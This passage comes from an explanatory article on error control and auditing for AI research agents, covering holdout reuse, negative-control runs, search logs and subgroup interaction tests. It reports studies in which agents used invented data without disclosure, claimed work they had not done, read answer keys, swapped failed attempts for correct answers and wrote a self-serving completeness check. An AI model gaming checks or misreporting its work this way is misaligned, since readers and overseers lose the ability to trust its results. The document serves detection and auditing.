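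Standard e-BH needs a maximum number of hypotheses set in advance, and a higher maximum makes every hypothesis harder to accept. DISCO, a method from Madras and colleagues, can instead use the number the agent actually tested. In exchange, the agent sees only roughly how strong the evidence for each hypothesis is, and must stop testing a hypothesis after a set number of rounds or once its e-value gets high enough. DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods with the same guarantee. But the agents in these tests could always collect more data by generating new model outputs, which an agent searching a fixed health survey can't do.

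### Holdout data and how it wears out

When there is only one dataset, the usual solution is to set part of it aside as holdout data, used only for testing findings made in the rest. The agent can search the rest freely. A researcher then writes down the exact finding and tests it once on the holdout data. The ordinary p value is valid because the search did not use those data. If the agent submits ten findings for testing, the p values still need correcting, but for ten tests instead of thousands.

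Each further use of the holdout data reveals something about them. Suppose the data cover 1,000 people and the outcome is a coin toss. An agent submits 100 random prediction rules and learns how accurate each one is. It reverses the rules that scored below 50%, then predicts each person's outcome by majority vote. The combined rule will be right for about 60% of these 1,000 people. A rule fixed in advance would almost never do that well by chance. But the combined rule will be right for only about half of new people. An agent can overfit the holdout data this way without intending to, just by keeping the changes that improve its score.

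Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). The analyst works with one part of the data and never sees the other part, the holdout. For each question the analyst asks, a program compares the answers from the two parts. If they roughly agree, it returns the answer from the analyst's part, which reveals almost nothing new. If they differ, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise added. For example, if a rule is 62% accurate in the analyst's part and 61% in the holdout, the analyst sees 62%. If the holdout figure is 51%, the analyst might see 52%. The program stops after a limited number of such corrections. The method lets the analyst ask many more questions, but the noise makes small effects harder to confirm.

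Giving the agent less feedback also helps protect the holdout data. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents build prediction models for eight datasets. In one condition, the agents learned only whether each new model beat the best so far, and they did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores. The limited feedback also makes the possible error easy to bound. With 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers leading to the last improvement. With 5,000 cases, allowing for all of these sequences widens the margin of error only from 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes a related method that gives the agent only the decision on each proposed change and divides the error rate among all possible histories of decisions.

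Even agents that saw exact scores showed no sign of overfitting in up to several hundred attempts. This agrees with earlier studies of machine learning, in which heavy reuse of test data did less damage than theory allows. Agents did overfit when the team gave them the individual validation cases and told them to maximise accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better than on untouched data. The team could detect this by giving a fresh agent only the training data and a short description of the method. The fresh agent failed to match the original score at all 38 of these checkpoints, and at only six of the other 64.

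These results are encouraging for prediction, where the validation sets had at least 5,000 cases and good methods made a large difference. They are weaker evidence about searches for small effects in a few hundred people, where luck accounts for much more of the variation in results. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires fixing each candidate before drawing a fresh sample to test it, which is still the safest rule. A holdout set is also a weaker test than new data because it shares any faults in the original data collection.

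### Subgroups found and estimated on the same data

Holdout data are especially useful for subgroup claims. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 mmHg in everyone, and an agent estimates its effect in 20 separate subgroups, each with a standard error of 2 mmHg. The largest estimate will average about 5.7 mmHg, almost three times the true effect. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for that subgroup will contain the true effect only about 60% of the time.

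If the agent instead picks the subgroup in one half of the data and estimates its effect in the other, the estimate will average 2 mmHg, as it should. But it will be less precise, with a standard error of 2.8 mmHg instead of 2. Gui, Small and Ren (2026), in *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies*, reduce this loss of precision by hiding part of each comparison instead of half the people. They pair each treated person with a similar untreated one. In a simple version of their method, the analyst can see the size of the difference within every pair, but not the direction of the largest difference in each subgroup. The analyst uses everything else to decide which subgroups look promising, then uses the hidden directions to check them.

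Shrinkage, the approach Greenland and Robins favoured, uses all the data for both steps. If the 20 estimates vary no more than chance would predict, a good model pulls them all towards the common value of 2 mmHg. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (Alam, Kundu and Linero, 2025) found that interval estimates from such models performed well even for subgroups chosen from the same data, while those from models without shrinkage performed very poorly. But the results depend on how much shrinkage the analyst builds in, and the paper also found that several reasonable methods gave very different results for how much an effect varied in the same dataset.

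Alam and colleagues also found that, in their framework, the obvious instruction, to look for the subgroups that differ most, favours subgroups whose effects are more uncertain. Findings in those subgroups are less likely to hold up in a later study.

### Running the search where there is nothing to find

All these methods depend on knowing something about how the agent works, such as how many tests it runs or what it has seen. A negative control run treats the agent as a black box. Researchers run the whole procedure on data known to lack the effect, usually made by shuffling outcomes among people, and check whether the agent still reports a discovery.

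Suppose an agent reports a discovery in 14 of 20 shuffled datasets and then reports one in the real data. Bayes' rule shows how much this should change anyone's mind:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of a report if the effect is real ÷ chance of a report if it is not)

The first chance can't be more than 1, and the control runs put the second, the false alarm rate, at about 0.7. The report therefore multiplies the odds of a real effect by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If the chance of a real effect was 10% beforehand, it is now at most 14%. With only 20 runs, the false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, but even 46% gives a multiplier of only 2.2.

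Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that this second chance is where generative AI does the most damage to science. A polished result impresses people because they imagine a huge number of ways it could have turned out, but an AI system may produce only a few kinds of output, all convincing. In their illustration, an observer thinks a result had a one in a million chance of appearing by luck. The system actually had 50 effective options, and someone tried 20 times and kept the best. The chance of a convincing result with no real effect was about 33%. If a real effect would have looked convincing 90% of the time, the result multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 2.7, not by the 900,000 the observer assumes. They call the difference phantom evidence.

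Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the underlying mathematics is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. The amount of phantom evidence depends on what we assume the observer imagines, but anyone can measure the false alarm rate. They stress that the control must include the entire procedure. If a user normally runs five sessions and keeps the best report, each control run must do the same. They add that improving a report's presentation, or asking a model to grade it on appearance alone, can't add information about whether the finding is true.

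*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* gives the most direct test of a real agent. It gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for a score from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent ran 100 times on each real dataset and, as a control, 100 times with every column shuffled, while details such as the column names were varied. For five datasets, the agent tended to answer yes and its scores were clearly different on the shuffled data. For another five, its average answer was no. For the last, about schools in California, it leaned towards yes with an average of 55.8, but its scores overlapped too much with those for shuffled data to be reliable. A single run could have produced a yes for any of the 11. A second agent estimated how stable each conclusion was, but its estimates were only weakly related to the truth, so asking an agent how confident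 it is can't replace the control runs.

Counting false alarms ignores the strength of each finding, so it is better to record the smallest p value from each control run. If there is no real effect, the chance that the smallest p value in the real data is lower than in all 20 control runs is 1 in 21, or about 5%. This comparison accounts for undeclared choices as well as the number of tests, because the agent makes its choices afresh in each run. Even zero false alarms in 20 runs is compatible with a false alarm rate of 14%, and showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a false alarm.

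Shuffling can't reveal confounding. In the vitamin D example, shuffling the depression scores breaks their link with time outdoors, the confounder, as well as with vitamin D. A careful agent will find nothing in the shuffled data and a strong association in the real data, so it will pass the check even though its causal claim is false. An agent can look for confounding by testing an outcome that vitamin D can't plausibly affect, such as wearing a seat belt. If people with more vitamin D also wear seat belts more often, they differ from people with less in ways other than vitamin D.

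Shuffled data can also be too unlike the real data. If patients from the same hospital resemble one another, shuffling individuals removes that resemblance and makes chance findings look rarer than they are. *When AI Does Science* (2025) describes a similar problem in checking three findings by the AI scientist Kosmos about how cells respond to radiation. Comparisons with controls such as random sets of genes supported one finding, left one unproven and showed one to be false. But the random sets treated genes as interchangeable, and genes in the same pathway tend to act together. Shuffling the outcomes in a trial of a drug that works also removes the overall benefit, so it doesn't show how often an agent mistakes a benefit shared by everyone for one limited to a subgroup.

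The table compares the main methods. An agent could defeat any of them without intending to:

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | How an agent could defeat it unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | The number of tests, including unreported ones | A limit on the chance of any false positive | Counting only the tests from its latest session |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Every p value, from tests that are independent or positively related | A limit on the expected share of false findings | Dropping failed tests or adding obvious facts |
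| Online control (LORD) | Valid p values in order, from data that earlier tests have not used | The same limit, without knowing the number of tests | Trying several versions of a test and submitting the best |
| E-values for one hypothesis | A valid p value for each relevant test, given what came before | A limit on the chance of accepting a false hypothesis, whenever the agent stops | Testing an idea on the data that suggested it |
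| e-BH | An e-value for each hypothesis and a maximum number of hypotheses | A limit on the expected share of false findings, however the tests are related | Replacing weak hypotheses with new ones and not counting the old |
| Holdout data, used once | Data the agent has never seen and a finding fixed beforehand | A valid test of that finding | Revising the finding after it fails and testing it again |
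| Reusable holdout | A program that controls every answer | Answers close to the truth over many questions | Finding exact scores in a log file or error message |
| Negative control run | Data without the effect but otherwise realistic | No fixed limit, but an estimate of how often the whole procedure gives false alarms | Noticing that the data look shuffled and being more careful than usual |

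## Checking the records behind a reported finding

Most methods for controlling errors depend on facts that a finished report can leave out, such as how many tests the agent ran and which data it had already seen.

A search log is the complete record of prompts, code, tests and outputs, including those the agent did not report. To count the tests and trace each number, a reader needs:

- every session on the dataset, including abandoned ones, with its date, exact model and full prompt
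- every version of the code that ran, the version of the data it used, and any random seeds (the starting numbers that make a random procedure repeatable)
- everything the code returned, including error messages and tables the agent only looked at
- a link from each number in the report to the run and line of output that produced it

The software around the agent should record the first three automatically. An account the agent writes afterwards can repeat the report's mistakes.

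### Faults that the paper doesn't show

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much a reader misses without these records. They studied two open-source systems from that year, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which carry out machine-learning research and write it up. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have been in the systems' training data. They tested for four possible faults, each in a separate experiment.

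| Possible fault | How the team isolated it | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy test datasets | Offered 20 datasets of rising difficulty under random names, with or without the best known score on each | Chose the first four on the list in about 80% of runs, with or without scores | Took 47% of its choices from the easiest of five levels when it saw the scores, and 18% when it didn't |
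| Training on the test data | Flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, so that an honest method should score no more than about 80% or 70% | Did not peek, but used partial or invented data in two of 20 runs | Did not peek, but used partial or invented data in five of 20 runs |
| Reporting only the flattering measure | Supplied two equally valid measures and altered the test data so that one looked worse | Showed no clear preference for the better result, but was swayed by which measure came first | Showed no clear preference, but used neither measure in 16 of 40 runs |
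| Picking the winner by its test results | Reversed the test results of five finished experiments and left their other results alone | Picked the experiment with the worst other results 10% of the time, up from 1% | Picked it 49% of the time, up from 0% |

The last fault matters most for data searches. The test data should be held out, so reversing the test results should not have changed the choice of experiment. A reader of the resulting paper would see one experiment with a good test score and no sign of the other four.

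The AI Scientist v2 sometimes used a smaller or invented dataset without disclosing this in its papers, which could seriously mislead readers. In three runs, it reported 100% accuracy where the flipped labels should have limited it to about 80% or 70%.

The team then asked an AI auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for each fault in 200 projects, half of which had it. Given only the paper, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Given the logs and code too, it was right 74.0% of the time. The team had to insert some of the rarer faults by hand, and these may have been easier to find than naturally occurring ones.

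Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. It caught 78% of the faulty ones. If 10 of 100 projects had a particular fault, the auditor would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag 27. A newer auditor would probably do better, but no auditor can count discarded experiments if it has only a paper that doesn't mention them.

### Follow-up papers by newer agents

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested nine more recent agents on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, each proposed a follow-up to one of their own papers and set the conditions it had to meet. The agents received these conditions in advance, along with the original paper, code and data. They had no time limit, and the team relaunched them up to five times to improve their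 work.

An AI judge checked each of the 135 submissions for integrity, completeness and scientific success. None passed all three checks, and 114 failed on integrity. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it.

A submission failed if it broke a single integrity condition. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the conditions, GPT-6 Astra passed 13 times, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 passed nine times each. The other six agents still never passed, so the strict rule does not explain their results.

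In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done. In 23, the agent used held-out data during development. Agents were told explicitly which files to keep, such as a dated plan, a training log for each run and a list of what they had tried, but in 128 submissions the required files were missing or inadequate.

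An agent can mislead itself with a faulty check. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a completeness check based on the script's list instead of the plan. The check showed "41/41" runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the agents being tested. It graded every submission four times, and a condition counted as met only if at least three gradings agreed. To check the grading, Lee and colleagues asked the original scientists to criticise agent-written papers without telling them which agent wrote each one. The judge agreed with all 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. The conditions also covered 94% of the 133 major weaknesses the scientists raised, and the judge agreed on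 83% of those. But this comparison started from the scientists' criticisms, so it could not show how often the judge failed sound work, and it did not directly test the integrity verdicts.

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a different judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade 30 of the submissions. It passed 12 on integrity, whereas the original judge had passed six. Both judges found the fewest failures in OpenAI's agents and the most in the open-weight ones. The count of 114 failures therefore depends partly on the judge, but the broad ranking looks more secure.

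### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh's team also checked whether the agents had invented their unsupported numbers. They examined 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 came from the result the paper described. Of the 53 that did not, 47 were real values from the wrong place in the agent's files. The other six had no source, though the agent may have calculated them and never saved them. After adjustment for how the team chose the sample, about 81% of unsupported numbers were real values from the wrong place.

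In one paper, the agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. In others, it reported one run's result as the average of three, or credited its new method with a result from the method it was trying to beat. Mixing up results in this way in a clinical dataset could lead an agent to support a claim about women with the result for men.

A simple search of the files for each reported number accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones, because a large set of results contains so many values that almost any number will match one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly altered values and certifies the reported number only if it fits better than all ten.

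The program certified 85 numbers, about a quarter of the total, and 78 of them (92%) were correctly attributed. Most of the numbers it did not certify were also correct, so a missing certification is a reason to check a number further, not evidence that it is wrong. A language model given the same evidence recognised far more of the correct numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven.

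The program certified an average of 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers but only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's. The AI judge had still rated Claude Opus 5.5 highly on integrity, possibly because it checked only a few headline numbers per paper. Agents could avoid most of these errors by having code insert each value from the results file instead of retyping it.

### Agents that run the code

The largest study of agents checking one another is *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors. Torres (2026) lists it in No. 036 of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, and Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 papers, mostly on small language models, and reviewed each other's work. In a shared ledger, they recorded which output file each of 1.92 million reported numbers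 came from, about 2,000 per paper. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

They were much worse at judging a paper from its text. The agents had founded a journal, and its referees, who saw only the text, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, even though these disclosed the weakness. An objection was therefore almost useless for telling a faulty draft from a corrected one.

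While the reviews were interrupted, the journal's agent editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent then checked its own submission and found leaked answers. Without them, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

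Running code also helped sort serious criticisms from minor ones. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor.

Some conclusions were wrong even though the numbers were accurate. Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Checking the numbers against a ledger cannot catch this mistake, because only the interpretation is wrong. Maier also notes that many agents ran on the same model families and shared blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent checkers. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents produced rigorous research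 but needed human guidance.

### Five checks, in order

Suppose an agent analyses the hospital trial of text reminders. It reports that reminders reduced missed appointments by nine percentage points among patients living more than 20 km away, but by only one point among the rest (interaction test, p = 0.004). Someone checking this finding could work through the log as follows:

1. Match the claims to the outputs. Find the line of output behind each of these numbers and read its label. The p value might come from a test of the distant patients alone, which would not show that the two groups differ. Then check a random sample of the report's other numbers. If 30 out of 30 are right, the checker can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of those numbers are wrong.
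2. Count the runs. Add up the tests from every session, and compare the number of sessions with the AI provider's usage records. If the agent ran 60 interaction tests, the Bonferroni correction raises the p value from 0.004 to 0.24. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI in which agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best for each dataset and barely disclosed it, if at all. Little of the claimed improvement survived once the evaluators removed selection that the task did not allow.
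3. Look for abandoned analyses. Compare successive versions of the code for changes in the outcome, the exclusions or the cut-offs. If the agent tried 5, 10 and 15 km before settling on 20, repeat the test with each of those distances. A difference that appears only at 20 km is much less convincing.
4. Rerun the code. Start from the original data on a clean system, because a script can otherwise read a saved answer left over from the agent's session. Look for shortcuts like those the journal editor found. A matching result shows that this code and data produce the finding, but not that it would appear in new patients.
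5. Compare the work with the dated plan. Make the checklist from the plan itself, to avoid the mistake behind "41/41". In this trial, the plan listed distance as exploratory and gave no cut-off, so the finding is at best an idea to test in other patients.

Matching the reported numbers to the records comes first because it takes little effort and can show at once that a claim has no basis. An agent can do much of this work, preferably one built on a different model from the agent under review. A person should then examine everything it flags and a sample of what it passes.

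### What an honest log can still hide

An accurate log may still leave out part of the search. The user might have explored the data in a spreadsheet beforehand, or a colleague might have run ten sessions from another account. The model's training data may have included published results from the same dataset. None of this would appear in the final project's log, even if nobody meant to hide it.

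Counting only formal tests can also understate how much the agent searched. If the agent prints a table of missed appointments in 24 subgroups and tests only the largest difference, the log contains one test, but the person counting should record 24. The log should therefore include everything the code returned.

The agent's written reasons are less reliable than its code and outputs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite studies showing that a model's stated reasoning need not match the process behind its answer. An agent might see that 20 km gives the lowest p value, then write that it chose 20 km because bus services stop there. The order of events in the log is better evidence than the agent's explanation.

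### Who answers for the finding

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue that scientists who use an agent must answer for its work. They say these scientists must oversee the agent carefully, disclose what it did, and respond to questions and concerns about the research. In their view, an agent can cause an error but can't be morally responsible for it, because current systems lack moral understanding and motivation. They compare the agent to a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop. The child caused the damage, but the parent who should have been watching may be to blame.

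If the agent does nearly everything and the human only approves the draft, nobody may have contributed enough to count as an author. Resnik and colleagues say that people should take a substantial part in the work from the start. If they have not, someone can still contribute usefully by auditing the data or reproducing the results, though Resnik and colleagues consider this less than ideal.

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Responsibility is not required for authorship* (2024) that scientific authors need not be answerable for their papers. One of his proposals would make each author responsible only for their own intellectual contribution. But Levy accepts that AI systems can't be answerable. Even if journals allowed them as authors, a reader who found an error would still need a person to contact.

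Current disclosure rules give that reader little help in checking a finding. *AI and authorship*, a 2026 statement of publishing norms, makes human authors solely accountable and tells them to verify code and statistical claims. It asks them to report the AI tool, its version and provider, the dates of use and the tasks it performed. An author could disclose all of this without revealing how many tests the agent ran.

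An essay described by The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, warns of a "responsibility gap" in which no human is clearly responsible for an AI system's errors. It suggests that institutions may need specialists to validate AI-assisted work. These specialists could carry out the five checks, but whoever commissions a search should still name one person in advance to answer for the result, and give that person the full log. They would need it to explain how a false finding arose.

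### The cost of full logs

Full records can be large and slow to check. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their program on the 135 submissions, 16 exceeded their storage limit of 10 gigabytes and another 15 exceeded a time limit of 20 to 40 minutes. Automated checking can still take much less time than the research itself. In Lee and colleagues' study, the agents took 1,943 hours to produce the submissions, and grading took 63 hours, about 3% as long. The 1,408 text reviews at the agents' journal cost $52.65, or less than four cents each, but they were hardly able to distinguish faulty drafts from corrected ones.

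Privacy is a harder problem because agents often print rows of data while they work, so a log from the hospital trial could contain patients' details. The data custodian could keep the full log and give outside readers the prompts, the code and a count of the tests, with patients' details removed. An independent auditor could inspect the rest under the same confidentiality rules as the hospital's staff.

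The amount of checking can depend on how people will use the finding. An engineer looking for a data error may need only the relevant code and output, while a hospital about to change its practice should work through all five checks. The team should keep the full log in both cases, because someone may later base a decision on an exploratory finding, and by then the team may be unable to reconstruct the discarded runs.

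## Testing whether an effect really differs between subgroups

Good records can show that an agent calculated its subgroup results correctly, but not that the effect really differs between the groups. The best-known warning about this comes from ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988) reports results for 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals. The trial randomly assigned patients to take aspirin or a placebo for a month. Within five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 patients in the aspirin group (9.4%) had died of vascular causes such as another heart attack or a stroke, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 in the placebo group (11.8%; p < 0.00001).

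The investigators also split the patients by star sign. Among people born under Gemini or Libra, aspirin seemed to do slight harm, with 150 deaths in the aspirin group and 147 in the placebo group. Among everyone else, there were 654 deaths with aspirin and 869 with placebo, a 28% reduction in the odds of death. According to Peto's *Current misconception 3* (2011), the team calculated the effect of aspirin for each of the 12 signs, then combined the signs with the least promising results. Among Capricorns, aspirin appeared to halve the death rate. According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the editors of The Lancet wanted a table of subgroup results, and the investigators agreed on condition that star signs came first.

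They used star signs to make a point about the rest of the table, where two medical characteristics gave results about as uneven. Aspirin seemed not to help people with diabetes or people who had already had a heart attack. A doctor could easily think of a biological reason for either result. But among the patients with an earlier heart attack, aspirin clearly reduced the number who had another one in hospital (38 of 1,454, against 66 of 1,483 on placebo), so it is hard to believe that it did nothing for them. When a treatment clearly works overall, chance will make it look useless in some subgroup. The overall result is usually a better guide to whether the treatment works there than the subgroup's own result.

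Chance can also make a treatment look too good. *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, a table from the cancer trialists' group EBCTCG, includes the earlier ISIS-1 trial of the heart drug atenolol. The drug had a significant benefit only for Leos, whose death rate fell by 71%, when the analysis counted deaths on the first two days, but only for Scorpios when it counted deaths over the first eight days.

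### Comparing the groups with each other

The most common mistake with subgroups is to test the effect in each one separately and compare the p values. Suppose a treatment improves a health score by 6 points in women and 2 points in men, each with a standard error of 2.5. The p value is 0.016 for women and 0.42 for men. An analyst might well conclude that the treatment works in women but not in men.

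An interaction test compares the two effects directly:

- difference between the effects = 6 − 2 = 4 points
- standard error of the difference = √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.5 points
- 4 / 3.5 = 1.13 standard errors from zero, which gives p = 0.26

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 11 points, so the treatment might work much better in women, equally well in both sexes, or somewhat better in men. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is 4 points (p = 0.02), and these data give no good reason to use a different figure for either sex.

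The same approach works for the claim by Kucharski's agent that more screen time was associated with fewer steps among the youngest people but more steps among the oldest. If each group had about 25 people, testing the difference between the two correlations gives p = 0.15. Correcting for the agent having picked two age groups out of four would raise that value.

An interaction test comparing Gemini and Libra with the other ten star signs gives a p value of about 0.002, which would look convincing in a report. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of 12, and a Bonferroni correction for 66 tests raises the p value to about 0.14. Even that correction is lenient, because the investigators could also have picked out one sign or three.

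Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, measured how often testing each subgroup separately misleads by simulating trials in which the treatment had the same effect in every subgroup. Depending on the type of trial, 7% to 64% of the simulated trials gave a significant result in only one subgroup. Interaction tests gave a false positive about 5% of the time, as expected.

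A calculation shows why the error is so common. If a trial with 80% power to detect its overall effect is split into two equal halves in which the effect is identical, each half has about 51% power. The chance that exactly one half gives a significant result is therefore 2 × 0.51 × 0.49, or about 50%.

*Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding* reports a trial of healthy older people in which aspirin did not significantly reduce strokes caused by blocked arteries. Among those aged 85 and over, there were 14 such strokes with aspirin and 24 with placebo, a significant reduction of about half. The researchers rightly discounted this result because the numbers were small and the test for a difference between age groups gave p = 0.15.

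Many trial reports have not included such a test. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* lists four surveys of trials from 1985 to 2006, in which between 6% and 43% of trials reported one. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* sets out the current reporting standard, under which researchers should give the estimated difference between the subgroups with its confidence interval, not just a p value. It is sensible to require the same of a research agent, because the interval shows readers how uncertain the estimate is.

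### Why interaction tests miss real differences

A non-significant interaction test doesn't show that the effect is the same in both subgroups, because these tests have low power. If a trial splits evenly into two subgroups, each has half the patients, so the standard error of its effect is √2 times that of the overall effect. Subtracting one subgroup's effect from the other's multiplies the standard error by √2 again, so the difference has twice the standard error of the overall effect. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it takes four times as many patients to estimate the difference as precisely as the overall effect.

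The table shows the consequences for a trial with 80% power to detect an overall effect of 4 points. The last column gives the sample size needed for 80% power to detect the difference.

| Effect in each half (points) | Difference | Power to detect the difference | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 8 | 80% | Same number |
| 6 and 2 | 4 | 29% | 4 times as many |
| 5 and 3 | 2 | 11% | 16 times as many |
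| 4.4 and 3.6 | 0.8 | 6% | 100 times as many |

Brookes and colleagues' simulations agree with this, including the 29% chance of detecting a difference as large as the overall effect. Their longer 2001 report adds that small differences are much more likely in practice than large ones. A trial that can reliably detect its main effect could therefore also detect that a treatment works in only one half of its patients, but it would usually fail to detect that a treatment works somewhat better in one half.

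*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, covers the case in the third row. About 108 of 1,000 such studies would report a significant difference. Because the significance filter affects interactions too, those 108 would overestimate the difference by a factor of about 3.5 on average, and about four of them would get its direction wrong.

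False positives can outnumber true ones even when researchers test just a few patient characteristics. *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* describes simulated trials with four characteristics, only one of which changed the treatment's effect. In a typical scenario, the test detected the real difference 10% of the time and gave a false positive about 5% of the time for each of the other three characteristics, so about three in five significant results were false.

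### The scale of measurement

Whether an effect differs between subgroups can depend on how the analyst measures it. Here are two invented drugs, each tested in patients at high and low risk of dying:

| | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with it | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, high risk | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 0.75 |
| Drug A, low risk | 4% | 3% | 1 point | 0.75 |
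| Drug B, high risk | 20% | 18% | 2 points | 0.90 |
| Drug B, low risk | 4% | 2% | 2 points | 0.50 |

Drug A has the same relative effect in both groups, but it prevents five times as many deaths per 100 patients in the high-risk group as in the low-risk group. Drug B prevents the same number of deaths per 100 patients in both groups, but its relative effect is much larger in the low-risk group. If a treatment works in both groups and their untreated risks differ, its effect can't be equal on both the relative and absolute scales. An agent could truthfully report a subgroup difference for either drug by choosing the scale that shows one, so the plan should specify which scale the interaction test will use.

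For a treatment decision, the risk difference usually matters more, because it gives the number of patients who benefit. The relative effect is often more stable across groups, so Peto recommends applying the overall relative reduction, as a rough guide, to each patient's own risk.

### Cut points and events after treatment began

ISIS-2 also tested streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots. Doctors expected it to work better the sooner a patient received it, so the investigators planned in the protocol to compare patients who entered the trial in three periods after their pain began. The drug reduced the odds of death by 35% in patients who entered within four hours, 16% at five to 12 hours and 21% at 13 to 24 hours.

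Suppose an analyst had been free to reduce these to two groups. A split after four hours compares reductions of 35% and 17%, and an interaction test gives a p-value of about 0.01. A split after 12 hours compares reductions of about 26% and 21%, and the difference is far from significant. The analyst could therefore use the same data to claim that delay matters or that it doesn't. Analysts can avoid choosing a cutoff by keeping a characteristic such as age or delay as a number and testing whether the effect changes steadily as it increases. This test can miss other patterns, such as a treatment that works best in middle age.

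Defining subgroups by something that happened after treatment began is a worse problem. In ISIS-2, for example, 98% of the placebo group completed their infusion, compared with 92% of the streptokinase group, where side effects were more common. An analyst might think it fairer to judge the drug only in patients who received all of it.

Comparing only patients who completed their treatment can make a useless drug look effective. In an invented example, 1,000 patients get a useless drug and another 1,000 get a placebo. Each group includes 100 frail patients. Half of the frail patients die, as do 5% of the others, so each group has 95 deaths. All the frail patients on the drug stop taking it because of side effects, but nobody stops taking the placebo. Among patients who completed their treatment, 45 of 900 died on the drug (5%) and 95 of 1,000 on placebo (9.5%), so the drug appears to cut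 deaths by almost half. An interaction test would not prevent this error, because randomisation no longer makes these two sets of patients comparable.

ISIS-2 avoided this mistake by keeping every patient in their randomly assigned group. A research agent can easily make it, because a dataset may list who completed treatment alongside age and sex. The simplest protection is to let the agent form subgroups only from characteristics recorded before treatment began.

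### A search through 738 subgroups

Automated searches can also test for the wrong thing. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines audits that look for bias in language models. Auditors ask a model to rate described people on traits such as anxiety, and want to know whether some combinations of identities affect the ratings in ways that the separate identities don't explain. This is a question about an interaction between two identities, and the statistics are similar to those for an interaction between a treatment and a type of patient.

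Many audits report a combination of identities if the model's ratings for it are further from the average, or from another reference group, than its ratings for either identity alone. Rahul and colleagues show why this is a mistake. Suppose a model rates women three points higher than the reference group on anxiety, and Muslims four points higher on depression. If the two effects add up, it will rate Muslim women three points higher on anxiety and four points higher on depression. That puts them five points from the reference group (√(3² + 4²) = 5), further than either identity alone, even though there is no interaction.

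To measure how often this happens, the team created 10,000 fictional Indian people with six attributes, including gender, caste and religion, and had language models rate them. They then used these ratings to build 150 datasets that kept the effect of each identity but removed all interactions. They tested 738 pairs of identities in each dataset. The usual criterion produced an average of 66 false interactions per dataset, and at least one in each.

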